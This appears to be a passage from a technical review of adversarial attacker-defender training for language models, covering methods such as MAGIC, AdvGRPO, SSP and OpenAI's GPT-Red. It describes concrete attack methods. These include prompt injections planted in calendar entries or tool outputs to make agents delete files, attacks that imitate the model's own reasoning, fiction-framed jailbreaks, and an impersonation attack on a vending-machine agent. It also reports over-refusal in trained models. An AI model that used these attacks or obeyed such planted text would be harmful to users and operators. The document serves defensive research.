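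Self-RedTeam's results for Llama also differ between studies. Liu and colleagues report that the trained model answered 93.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, while Paulus and colleagues measured 72.8%. Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy from the public code, so the two figures come from different models and different tests.

The comparison within the AdvGame paper is more reliable. In it, AdvGame's Qwen model was much safer than Self-RedTeam's, but non-zero-sum rewards may not be the reason. AdvGame also used separate networks, side-by-side comparisons and a larger judge, and each training run could use up to 768 GPU-hours, compared with about 8 to 16 for Self-RedTeam on the same type of GPU. The paper's experiments varied the judge, the training algorithm and whether the attacker learned, but didn't include a zero-sum version of AdvGame.

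*MAGIC* provides some evidence that the zero-sum form isn't the main problem. It uses almost the same zero-sum rewards as Self-RedTeam, but trains two separate networks and first teaches the attacker to disguise requests. In its tests on Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on WildJailbreak was 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam, and the two models answered similar shares of the harmless requests (96.8% and 98.0%). *MAGIC* used the same judge, Qwen3Guard, for training and testing, which could favour its own model. But when Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam with that judge, attack success in their tests fell only from 48.9% to 44.1%, so the training judge probably explains only a small part of the gap.

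## Keeping attackers and base network in step during training

GRPO provides no learning signal when every attempt in a group earns the same reward, even if the reward is well balanced, so both sides learn more slowly once either wins nearly every time. Developers can try to prevent this by adjusting the rewards, the order of updates or the attacker's starting point, or by reusing old attacks.

### How the signal disappears

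Suppose the judge gives yes-or-no rewards and every attack has the same chance $p$ of success. A group of $n$ attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

A group of attempts carries a signal only if it contains both successes and failures. For groups of eight and a success rate of $p$, the probability of this is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. About 94% of groups carry a signal at a 30% success rate ($1-0.3^8-0.7^8\approx 0.94$), but only about 15% do at 2% ($1-0.02^8-0.98^8\approx 0.15$). An attacker that wins 98% of the time causes the same problem, because the formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$.

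| Attack success rate | Groups of 4 with a signal | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 16 with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 30% or 70% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

Larger groups help, but at a 2% success rate each group would need about 140 attempts for 94% of groups to contain both successes and failures again. The true share of such groups is also usually lower than in the table, because some goals are harder than others. If half the attempts succeed on 4% of the goals and none succeed on the rest, the average success rate is still 2%, but only about 4% of groups of eight contain both outcomes.

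The two sides also learn from different groups. The attacker learns from several attacks written for one goal, while the base network learns from several replies to one attack. Suppose half of the attacks always work and the other half never do. Nearly all of the attacker's groups then contain both successes and failures. The base network's replies to any one attack, however, are either all violations or all safe, so it learns nothing even though the overall success rate is 50%.

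In practice, the base network is more likely to get ahead of the attacker than the reverse. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the base network dominates when neither side was trained beforehand, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. The attacker then gets little training signal, so it improves slowly and stays behind. A base network that falls behind can recover more easily, because a chat model can usually produce a refusal, and one refusal in a group of violations is enough to learn from.

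### Getting a signal from one-sided groups

One remedy is a graded score, as in AdvGRPO, the method from Bullwinkel and colleagues. The judge rates how well a reply fits the attacker's goal, how harmful it is and how detailed it is, then combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. A reply that partly complies therefore scores higher than a refusal. The attacker also earns a reward for the quality of its prompts, and this reward can vary even when every attack fails.

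This can get an attacker started even when it almost never succeeds at first. A Qwen3.5-9B attacker succeeded on 0% of a set of harmful goals against GPT-4.1 before training and 79% afterwards. At first the attacker often refused the task in its reasoning, so the researchers added a reward for concise reasoning that stuck to the goal. The refusals stopped after around ten steps.

With graded scores, a tiny difference in the judge's ratings can count as much as a real success, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If seven attacks score 0 and one scores 0.01, that one gets an advantage of about +2.65, the same as if it had scored 1.

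Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with harmless requests in *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*. Their method, EvoSafety, freezes the base network and trains a small defence model to write a safety message in front of each prompt. Their harmless requests are maths questions that a model reliably answers correctly, so a wrong answer was probably caused by the message. Because most groups then contain only correct answers, they give a correct answer 0.8 points plus up to 0.2 for being short. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by length, and normalisation gives that difference full weight even though the bonus is small. This may do little damage in school maths, but it could be a problem for questions that need long answers.

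Another option is to give more weight to tasks that the base network sometimes fails. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, train an attacker to write whole tasks for an agent, including the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the text the tools return. The base network tries each task several times. It gains or loses a point for safety and another for completing the legitimate part of the task. Each task $i$ then gets the weight

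$$w_i=1+\lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i-\bar\sigma}{\max_j|\sigma_j-\bar\sigma|}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the base network's rewards on that task and $\bar\sigma$ is the average over tasks written from the same starting information. Training multiplies both networks' advantages for the task by this weight.

The weight changes the size of an update but not its direction, which can work against its purpose. Suppose the attacker writes two tasks, one that the base network always fails and one that it fails half the time. The second is more useful, but the attacker's advantages are +1 for the first and −1 for the second. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weighting changes these to +0.5 and −1.5, which pushes the attacker away from the second task harder than before. If the base network never failed the first task, the weighting would instead strengthen the push towards the second, as intended.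 The weighting should therefore help most when the attacker is behind the base network.

In experiments with Qwen3-8B, weighting both sides lowered attack success on Agent-SafetyBench, a test of unsafe behaviour in agents that use tools, from 22.9% to 17.8%. It also raised the score on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the agent must plan its actions, from 36.7% to 43.7%. Weighting only the attacker's updates lowered attack success further, to 14.1%, but cut the ALFWorld score to 29.1%.

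### Updating together or in turn

Developers can update both networks from the same episodes or freeze one while the other learns. The five methods below do this differently. SSP is the self-play method from *Be Your Own Red Teamer*.

| Method | Updates | Weights | Attacker's start | Use of old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC* | In turn, 15 steps each | Separate | Imitation of written attacks | None |
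| AdvGRPO | In turn, 10 steps each | Separate | Reinforcement learning against a fixed model | None |
| SSP | Together | Shared | Same model as the base network | Replay of failures |
| EvoSafety | In turn, 100 to 250 steps each | Separate | Imitation | Past attacks in the defence model's input |
| AgentSafeEvo | Together | Separate | Imitation of written tasks | None |

Training the two sides in turns gives the learning side a fixed opponent, which makes its problem easier and brings it closer to a best response. *MAGIC* alternates for this reason and trains the base network first. However, the frozen side still has to generate text that it doesn't learn from. If a turn is long, the learning side may also start winning every time and lose its training signal before the other side can respond.

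Updating the attacker and base network together lets both learn from each episode. If the attacker writes four tasks and the base network tries each one four times, the 16 episodes provide one group for the attacker and four for the base network. The attacker's reward is also less noisy because it is averaged over four attempts. In *MAGIC*, the base network replies only once to each attack while the attacker is learning, so an attack that works 60% of the time counts as a failure 40% of the time. However, updating together means each side learns against a changing opponent, and repeating long tasks with tools takes a lot of compute.

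Bullwinkel and colleagues compared turns of ten steps with turns of one step, using three 300-step training runs for each. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with ten-step turns and 22.9% with one-step turns, a difference well within the variation between runs. On DAN, a set of jailbreak prompts shared online, the rates were 22.9% and 28.2%, with standard deviations of almost 6 points. They call the one-step version "without alternating", but the attackers and base network still take turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether updating them simultaneously would be better or worse.

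All five methods use schedules fixed in advance. EvoSafety trains its attacker for 200, 200, 100 and 100 steps over four rounds, and its defence model for 250, 250, 100 and 100. A schedule could instead depend on the attacker's success rate, for example by giving the attacker extra steps whenever that rate is below 10%.

Developers also have to decide when to stop training. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the version of the base network from when the attacker's reward levels off, because they think further training would only fit the network to a narrow set of attacks. Their attacker almost always presented its requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. Adding a reward for less predictable wording made its attacks somewhat more varied, but its success rate fell from 84% to 73%, and it still relied on a few fictional or professional settings.

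### Warm starts and curricula

The attacker in *MAGIC* gets a warm start by learning to imitate rewritten requests and the reasoning that another language model wrote to explain each rewrite. AdvGRPO instead uses a curriculum, training in stages of increasing difficulty. Its attacker first practises single messages against GPT-4.1, then trains alongside a Qwen2.5-7B base network. Attackers that hold whole conversations go through another stage after the single messages.

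Removing an attacker's safety training is not enough to make it effective. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 23% of single-message attacks on GPT-4.1, and a version stripped of its refusals succeeded in 22.5%. After AdvGRPO training, the success rate was 79%.

When Bullwinkel and colleagues left out the practice stage, the attack success rate against the trained base network rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on HarmBench and from 21.8% to 32.1% on WildJailbreak. The HarmBench difference is about twice its standard error. The WildJailbreak difference is larger but less certain, because results without the practice stage had a standard deviation of 16.9 points over three runs.

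The corresponding experiment in *MAGIC* had the opposite effect on attack success. When the base network was trained against an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, 8.0% of WildJailbreak attacks on it succeeded, compared with 19.8% when it was trained against the warm-started attacker. But it also answered fewer of the harmless requests (87.6% compared with 96.8%).

The treatment of harmless requests may explain this. In *MAGIC*, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests, and an unskilled attacker probably gives the base network poor practice in telling them apart. AdvGRPO leaves harmless requests in plain wording, so the attacker's skill affects only the harmful half of the training data.

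This could also explain why the base network in AdvGRPO answered fewer harmless requests when trained against a stronger attacker. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered from 95.6% to 88.8%. Only harmful requests had elaborate disguises in training, so the base network could have learned to refuse anything that looked disguised. Each result comes from a single training run.

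### A moving attacker against a frozen one

Two papers test whether the attacker needs to keep learning. In both, the frozen attacker had a warm start and wrote new attacks throughout training, but its weights didn't change. The AgentSafeEvo results come from runs without task weighting, so the runs differ only in whether the attacker keeps learning. MSB is a set of attacks on an agent's tools, and ToolHop has questions that require several tools in sequence.

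| Test | Original network | Frozen attacker | Moving attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MAGIC*: attack success, WildJailbreak | 70.1% | 12.7% | 19.8% |
| *MAGIC*: harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 99.2% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| *MAGIC*: harmless requests answered, XSTest | 94.0% | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| *MAGIC*: win rate, AlpacaEval | 33.7% | 23.5% | 33.2% |
| AgentSafeEvo: attack success, Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
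| AgentSafeEvo: attack success, MSB | 60.4% | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| AgentSafeEvo: score, ALFWorld | 30.3% | 30.9% | 36.7% |
| AgentSafeEvo: score, ToolHop | 21.8% | 39.4% | 40.1% |

In AgentSafeEvo, the moving attacker led to better results on every measure in this comparison. In *MAGIC*, it made the base network more useful but less resistant to attack. This pattern was stronger with Llama-3.1-8B, where switching from a frozen attacker to a moving one raised attack success from 2.8% to 28.1% and the share of harmless requests answered from 68% to 96%.

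The reward may explain the difference. In most of AgentSafeEvo's attacked tasks, the base network must finish some legitimate work to earn the full reward, so it can't do well by refusing everything. The base network in *MAGIC* can become more resistant to attack by refusing anything suspicious, and training against a frozen attacker seems to have taught it to do that.

Some figures in *MAGIC* are inconsistent, so small differences between versions of its method are weak evidence. For the Qwen network trained on plain harmful requests without an attacker, it reports an attack success rate of 12.7% in one table and 2.4% in another. For the full method on Llama, it reports both 14.7% and 28.1%.

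The final attacker also did much worse against the trained network in *MAGIC* than in AgentSafeEvo. In *MAGIC*, it succeeded with 58% of harmful requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B but 9% against the trained version. An untrained attacker did slightly better against the trained version, at 10.5%. In AgentSafeEvo, the final attacker succeeded in 93% of tasks against the original network and 50% against the trained one.

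At a 9% attack success rate, only about 31% of *MAGIC*'s groups of four would contain both successes and failures. The paper interprets the attacker's stalled progress as a sign that the game was settling into an equilibrium, but the attacker may have had too little signal to learn from. AgentSafeEvo's attacker, which succeeded 50% of the time, still had plenty. That helps further training, but an agent that fails against half of these attacks isn't safe to use.

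### Replaying old attacks

Keeping the sides evenly matched doesn't stop the base network from forgetting. Saving attacker checkpoints is one solution, but it requires storing and running whole networks. SSP stores individual failures instead. Goals the attacker does badly on go into a pool for later practice, and attacks that get a harmful reply go into a second pool.

To choose what to replay, SSP scores each stored item $i$ with

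$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the reward on the most recent try, $n_i$ is the number of times training has replayed the item, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c=\sqrt 2$. The first part favours items that the model still handles badly, and the second favours items it has rarely replayed. An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5.

Difficulty has less influence than this suggests. Stored items have rewards below 0.5, so the first part differs by at most 0.5 between items. The pools settle at about 80 items each, and at that size an item's first replay lowers the second part by about 0.87. An item with no replays therefore always comes before an item with one, however hard the replayed item is.

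The threshold also removes some attacks too early. A moderately harmful reply, rated 3 out of 5, gives the base network exactly 0.5, so the attack counts as solved and leaves the pool. In the paper's tests, the same rating counts as a violation.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports attack success for SSP and three reduced versions. The averages over its six attack methods are:

| Base network | Full SSP | Random choice of replays | No replay | Two separate models |
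|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.5% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 11.3% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.1% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Mistral3-8B | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.5% | 8.0% |

Replay helped on average for all four networks. The scoring rule made almost no difference on Mistral, where random choice did better against three of the six attacks. On Qwen, most of the benefit came from the scoring rule, which is surprising because the rule is so similar to replaying everything in rotation. After SSP training, in which every goal was harmful, the Qwen, Llama and Mistral models refused about a quarter of the safe requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

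Without replay, the attacker's and base network's rewards mirrored each other around 0.5, which the paper attributes to forgetting. With replay, both rose. But SSP's two rewards always add up to 1 in a live episode, so the curves would mirror each other whether or not the model forgot anything. An average near 0.5 may even be good, since it means the sides are evenly matched. Both curves can rise together only because of the replayed items, where the attacker and the base network practise on different material. A better test of forgetting would run old attacks against later checkpoints.

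### Storing attacks outside the weights

EvoSafety stores old attacks as text that the networks can look up. Its attacker receives two entries from a library of attack techniques, each with a small program and a written description. Its defence model receives the two most similar attacks from a memory bank of past prompts, which grows as the attacker finds new attacks that succeed. Developers can extend either store without retraining anything.

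The attacker succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 98.5% of the time with the library and 47% without it. With the memory bank, the defence model let through 2.4% of attacks from methods represented in the library, compared with 7.9% without the bank.

Zhang and colleagues also tested forgetting directly. They continued training with new attack techniques, then tested the defence model on both new and old ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the base network, the success rate of new attacks fell from 12.5% to 2.3%, while the rate for old ones barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.6%. Both measurements used the memory bank, so they don't show whether the bank prevented forgetting or whether little would have occurred without it.

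Adding recent attacks to the memory bank, with no further training, helped less consistently. Against an attack method not used in training, it lowered the attack success rate from 14.8% to 4.3% with a 4-billion-parameter base network, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% with the 70-billion-parameter one. The approach also does not make the base network more robust, so the protection disappears if someone runs the network without the defence model.

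### Shared or separate weights

*MAGIC* argues that the two roles pull Self-RedTeam's shared weights in opposite directions, so it trains separate networks. The only direct comparison among these five papers favours sharing. On all four base networks, attack success was higher when SSP used two separate models than when it used one shared model, and splitting the model hurt more than removing replay.

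A shared model may do better because what it learns about writing attacks also helps it recognise them. *MAGIC*'s lead over Self-RedTeam doesn't refute this, since the lead could also come from *MAGIC*'s warm-started attacker. But SSP trains only on harmful goals, so its result may not hold when the base network also has to answer disguised harmless requests.

### Which choices have experiments behind them

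Warm starts and moving attackers have the most support, with two controlled comparisons each. The evidence for both is mixed, because *MAGIC* found that they improved helpfulness but also raised attack success. The case for a moving attacker is currently strongest in agent tasks, where the base network has legitimate work to finish.

Of the work covered here, only SSP directly tests replay and shared weights, with one test of each. Stored opponents helped only a little in *CoER*, so replay may not help much in other settings. The evidence for task weighting also comes from one paper, and the experiment on turn length found no clear difference between one step and ten.

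The remaining choices rest mostly on practice, since none of the five papers compares updating both sides together with taking turns, varies the ratio of attacker steps to base-network steps, or tests which side should go first. Turns of 200 steps or more have also not been tested against shorter ones, although the calculation of lost signal suggests that they carry the greatest risk. A developer can easily check for that risk by logging, for each side, the share of groups whose rewards are all equal.

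## GPT-Red: the method at the scale of a production model

Most of the experiments described so far trained models of 14 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI has used learned attackers on its production models. Its July 2026 attacker, GPT-Red, reverses the usual arrangement, with a single attacker training against a population of base networks.

Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much compute to train GPT-Red as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 production model. They call it the largest documented safety training run. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They mixed ordinary tasks with the attacks during training so that it would stay good at skills like following instructions.

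### Production models before GPT-Red

Developers had already trained production models to resist attacks, but those attacks mostly came from human testers, prompted language models or real incidents. Wallace and colleagues argue that such collections are too small, because a model can learn the particular attacks in them and stay vulnerable to different ones.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier production case at Google. The team continuously ran a suite of automated attacks against successive versions of Gemini and used the results to harden the model. Defences that did well against fixed attacks did much worse once the attacks adapted to them. Wallace and colleagues group this report with work that only prompts models to attack, or that trains attackers on narrow goals in a few settings. Choquette-Choo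 and Nasr worked on the Gemini report and later on GPT-Red.

In December 2025, OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). The IH-Challenge dataset followed in March 2026. Its tasks contain conflicts between more and less trusted instructions, and a program checks how the model resolves them. Training GPT-5-Mini on this dataset, with new attacks generated during training, raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. GPT-Red's direct prompt-injection tasks are an expanded version of IH-Challenge.

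OpenAI also trained earlier production models on attacks from weaker precursors of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI has named both as the first). So several of the models OpenAI compares with GPT-5.6 had already trained against learned attackers.

### The training loop

Wallace and colleagues call their method self-play, although the attacker and the base networks are separate models. Both sides start as models that reason before they answer. Each iteration has seven steps:

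1. Draw an environment, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and one of the base networks.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and give the attacker a goal that fits the situation.
3. Let the attacker try drafts on the base network until it submits a final attack. The drafts and the replies to them play no further part.
4. Check that the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns zero.
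5. Insert the attack at the chosen place and let the base network continue from there.
6. Score both sides with rewards specific to the environment.
7. Update the attacker and the base network by reinforcement learning.

For example, a user might ask an agent to find a free afternoon in a shared calendar. When the agent opens an entry, the program pauses it, and the attacker rewrites the entry's description to try to make the agent delete a folder. The agent then continues as if the calendar had always contained that text. The attacker succeeds if the agent deletes the folder, and the base network succeeds if it leaves the folder alone and finds a free afternoon.

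Because the drafts don't count, the base network trains only on attacks that the attacker chose to submit. These are harder than a random sample of attempts would be, but each training example can require many runs of the base network.

### What the attacker sees, and how it tests drafts

GPT-Red can edit only one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but it has more information than most outside attackers would. It usually gets the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. After testing a draft, it sometimes gets everything the base network did in response, and often the probabilities that the network gave to its tokens. This information helps in training, but it means GPT-Red's success rate isn't an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

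The attacker has a terminal and a tool for querying the base network. It saves a draft as a file and passes the file's location to the tool, which inserts the draft, runs the base network and returns the outcome and judges' comments. The attacker can then edit part of the file instead of rewriting the whole attack. It can also write programs that generate and test many variants at once.

In one episode that Wallace and colleagues published, the base network had to pick out the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red, the attacker, had to make it pick the wrong one. GPT-Red wrote a script that tested five wordings five times each. Four worked every time and the other worked once, so it submitted one of the four. In another episode, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by repeatedly dividing up the remaining possibilities, as in a number-guessing game.

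To measure what the tool adds, the researchers had a frozen attacker use the same number of queries either to make independent attempts or to revise its drafts based on the results. Revision succeeded on a larger share of IH-Challenge test cases, counting a case as a success if any attempt worked, and its lead grew with the number of queries. Training adds to this advantage. In a separate test, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries and also tended to use the tool more.

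### Turning ordinary tasks into attack environments

Wallace and colleagues build attack scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train its models' general abilities, letting the attacker control one part of each task. This avoids writing thousands of realistic scenarios by hand, which would be slow. As OpenAI adds new kinds of tasks to its training, it can convert those too.

The indirect prompt injections cover four kinds of work:

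| Kind of work | What the attacker can edit |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | The text of one website |
| Connected services such as email and calendars | One item, such as the body of an email |
| Tools defined by outside developers | One tool's output, if it could contain untrusted material |
| Coding | Selected local files or one tool response |

Typical goals are to extract simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. In other environments, the attacker has access to an image generator and might alter an advertisement in a screenshot or add an annotation to a scanned document. Others are jailbreak environments, and some of these last several turns, so the attacker can steer a harmless conversation towards a forbidden request.

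The rewards vary with the kind of attack. For direct prompt injection, which a program grades, the two sides often get opposite rewards. For jailbreaks, the attacker tries to raise the rubric's harm score and the base network tries to lower it. For indirect prompt injection, separate checks determine whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the base network finished its original task, so the base network can't earn the full reward by refusing everything.

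### Learned attackers against frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues tested the training method on IH-Challenge tasks, using a smaller GPT-5 model as the base network and a model without safety training as the attacker. They compared training against a frozen attacker that worked from a prompt, a frozen attacker that could also test drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. Training against the learning attacker improved the base network fastest and made it the most robust in held-out tests of direct prompt injection.

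The attacker's success rate rose each time it found an approach that worked, then fell as the base network learned to resist that approach. Simple attempts to override the system message came early in training, while more complex attacks, such as text that imitates the base network's own reasoning, appeared only later.

Neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of training the attacker from the benefit of letting it keep adapting. The distinction matters for GPT-5.6, which did not train jointly with the final GPT-Red. OpenAI finished GPT-Red's joint training first, then used the attacker, which was no longer learning, to write attacks for GPT-5.6's training. A developer deciding whether to train a production model jointly with an attacker would want a comparison with an attacker that was trained and then frozen, which this experiment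 doesn't include.

In another experiment, the researchers matched saved attackers with saved base networks from different stages of a run. Later attackers almost always did better against every version of the base network, including the early ones. This fits a mostly transitive game, where stronger attackers beat all the opponents that weaker ones beat, and gives little sign of the cycling that would make old attackers valuable. But the experiment covers only one kind of task, and it tests whether attackers forget how to beat old base networks. ARLAS keeps its old attackers for a different reason, to stop the base network from forgetting how to resist them.

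Training an attacker alone against a fixed base network gave worse results. These attackers did well mainly against the model they had trained on and were more likely to repeat one strategy.

### Many base networks instead of many attackers

In early runs with a single base network, the attacker often narrowed to one class of attack, even though the base network was also learning. Adding more base networks reduced this problem, especially when they were robust to different attacks.

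A made-up example shows why. Suppose there are three base networks and three specialised attacks, each of which works 60% of the time on a different network and never on the other two. A fourth attack works 30% of the time on every network. An attacker that faces only the first network does best by always using the attack specialised for it. An attacker that faces all three equally often and can't tell them apart does best by always using the fourth attack, because each specialised attack would average only 20%. Both attackers end up using a single attack. If the second attacker can test drafts first, it can work out which network it is facing and succeed 60% of the time, but it has to keep using all three specialised attacks to do so.

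So several opponents may not be enough to keep an attacker's attacks varied. The opponents also need different weaknesses, and the attacker needs a way to find out which weakness its current opponent has, such as GPT-Red's drafting tool.

Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker adapts in this way by training one against nine frozen base networks. They then tried the attacks it had found for each network on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which the researchers take as evidence that the attacker had tailored them. That is plausible, but some attacks would fail to transfer simply because some networks are harder to attack than others.

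The researchers say the population trains at the same time as the attacker. But for the final run, they list OpenAI's past models, up to and including GPT-5.5, without specifying how many were still learning. The experiment with nine networks suggests that an attacker can learn tailored attacks even when its opponents are frozen.

None of this shows that a population of attackers is unnecessary, because there is no direct comparison between GPT-Red and several attackers trained on the same total compute. OpenAI's test sets give some reason to make that comparison. Several of them contain attacks from separate training runs, in which the attackers developed different specialities. One specialised in imitating the base network's reasoning, another in fake conversations that contain new system instructions, and a third in short messages with unusual formatting. Vinitsky and colleagues relied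 on this kind of difference when they trained robots against a population of attackers.

OpenAI also has a population of attackers in a looser sense, because it trained successive production models on attacks from successive precursors of GPT-Red. A developer with less compute might get some of the same variety by saving the attackers from a few short runs. At OpenAI's scale, training one attacker that can tailor its attacks may be a better use of compute than training several, but nobody has published an experiment that settles the question.

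### GPT-Red against people and real systems

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers by reusing scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the base network. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

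Part of that gap comes from the tool for testing drafts. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it couldn't test its drafts, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people at red teaming in general, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that it never tries.

The researchers also ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved extracting data from a coding agent, three times each. Both models could choose which task to try and carry lessons from one task to the next. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks.

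A third test used a live vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs that talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. It used invented message data to pose as a trusted administrator. It had first practised on a close simulation of the agent, which an ordinary customer wouldn't have. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and reported in July that tests of new safeguards were under way.

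### The effect on GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a base network, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each broad kind of task and all coding-agent tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. The coding result is the most useful because it shows some protection in a kind of work where the model was not trained on any of these attacks.

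In a new exercise based on the competition scenarios, GPT-Red wrote new attacks against each model and could test its drafts. Its success rate fell with each generation from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This figure is not directly comparable with the robustness of 50% to 89% on the held-out attacks, because those attacks were selected for having already worked well, while the exercise averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including poor ones.

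Resistance improved most against attacks that imitate the base network's reasoning. The network can treat the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and act on it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered this class of attack, as did another research group independently at about the same time. The test attacks came from an attacker that specialised in the class, so the result shows that training can fix a known weakness, which is easier than resisting an attack nobody has found yet.

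OpenAI later published the average success rates of indirect attacks on the three sizes of GPT-5.6. They were 3.77% for Sol (the largest), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Sol failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks.

These are rates per attempt, and an attacker can usually try more than once. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that a sizable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% success rate would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but a low average still offers little protection to an agent that reads many hostile pages.

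### What the GPT-5.6 results leave open

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness remains far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks. Errors in labels and rewards also prevent any model from scoring perfectly on some tests. However, their competition exercise makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice, because it leaves out the safeguards around a deployed model.

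There is also no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks for comparison. The comparisons use older models, which differ from GPT-5.6 in general abilities and in the rest of their training. It seems very likely that GPT-Red's attacks account for much of the improvement on attacks like its own, but the size of their contribution is unknown.

OpenAI built the attacker, trained the base network, wrote most of the tests and graded them. It also keeps GPT-Red internal, which is sensible for a model trained to attack others but prevents outside researchers from repeating the work. The most favorable figures, 0.05% and below 4%, come from using GPT-Red to attack a model that had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

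GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set that people wrote against earlier models during the competition. This is better evidence because the attacks didn't come from GPT-Red, but the people who wrote them couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

OpenAI reports that it tested for over-refusal with dedicated tasks and that the training did not affect normal capabilities. Wallace and colleagues don't give the over-refusal scores in their technical paper, so outsiders can't judge the trade-off as they can for Self-RedTeam or AdvGame.

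### GPT-6 Astra and later work

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and continued to scale up the GPT-Red approach in its training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, gives results from OpenAI's own tests and from the security company Gray Swan:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection, OpenAI's test: attack success per query | 3.77% | 0.21% |
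| Indirect prompt injection, Gray Swan's test: at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections. OpenAI retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

The improvement is about eighteenfold on OpenAI's test and about threefold on Gray Swan's, which used 1,810 selected attacks on coding, tool use and computer use. The tests count differently, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still only a 3.5-fold improvement. Part of what Astra learned may therefore be specific to the kinds of attack that OpenAI's attackers produce. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests also use different scenarios, but it is a reason to give the outside result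 more weight.

Progress on jailbreaks has been less steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6, as updated in August 2026, did only about as well as their recent predecessors against attackers that adapt over several turns. The models were tested at their lowest reasoning settings. This result would be expected if GPT-Red's training had concentrated on prompt injection, although OpenAI describes the results as directional.

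Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for Astra came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The multi-turn tests also used held-out attackers, which were quite different from those used in training. Astra improved on earlier models in both kinds of test. Holding out a whole attacker is a stricter check than holding out some of one attacker's attacks, because a network can learn to recognise an attacker's habits.

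Not all of the gains carried over to GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Robustness in one model evidently doesn't transfer automatically to the next, so a developer has to repeat the tests, and probably some of the training, with every release.

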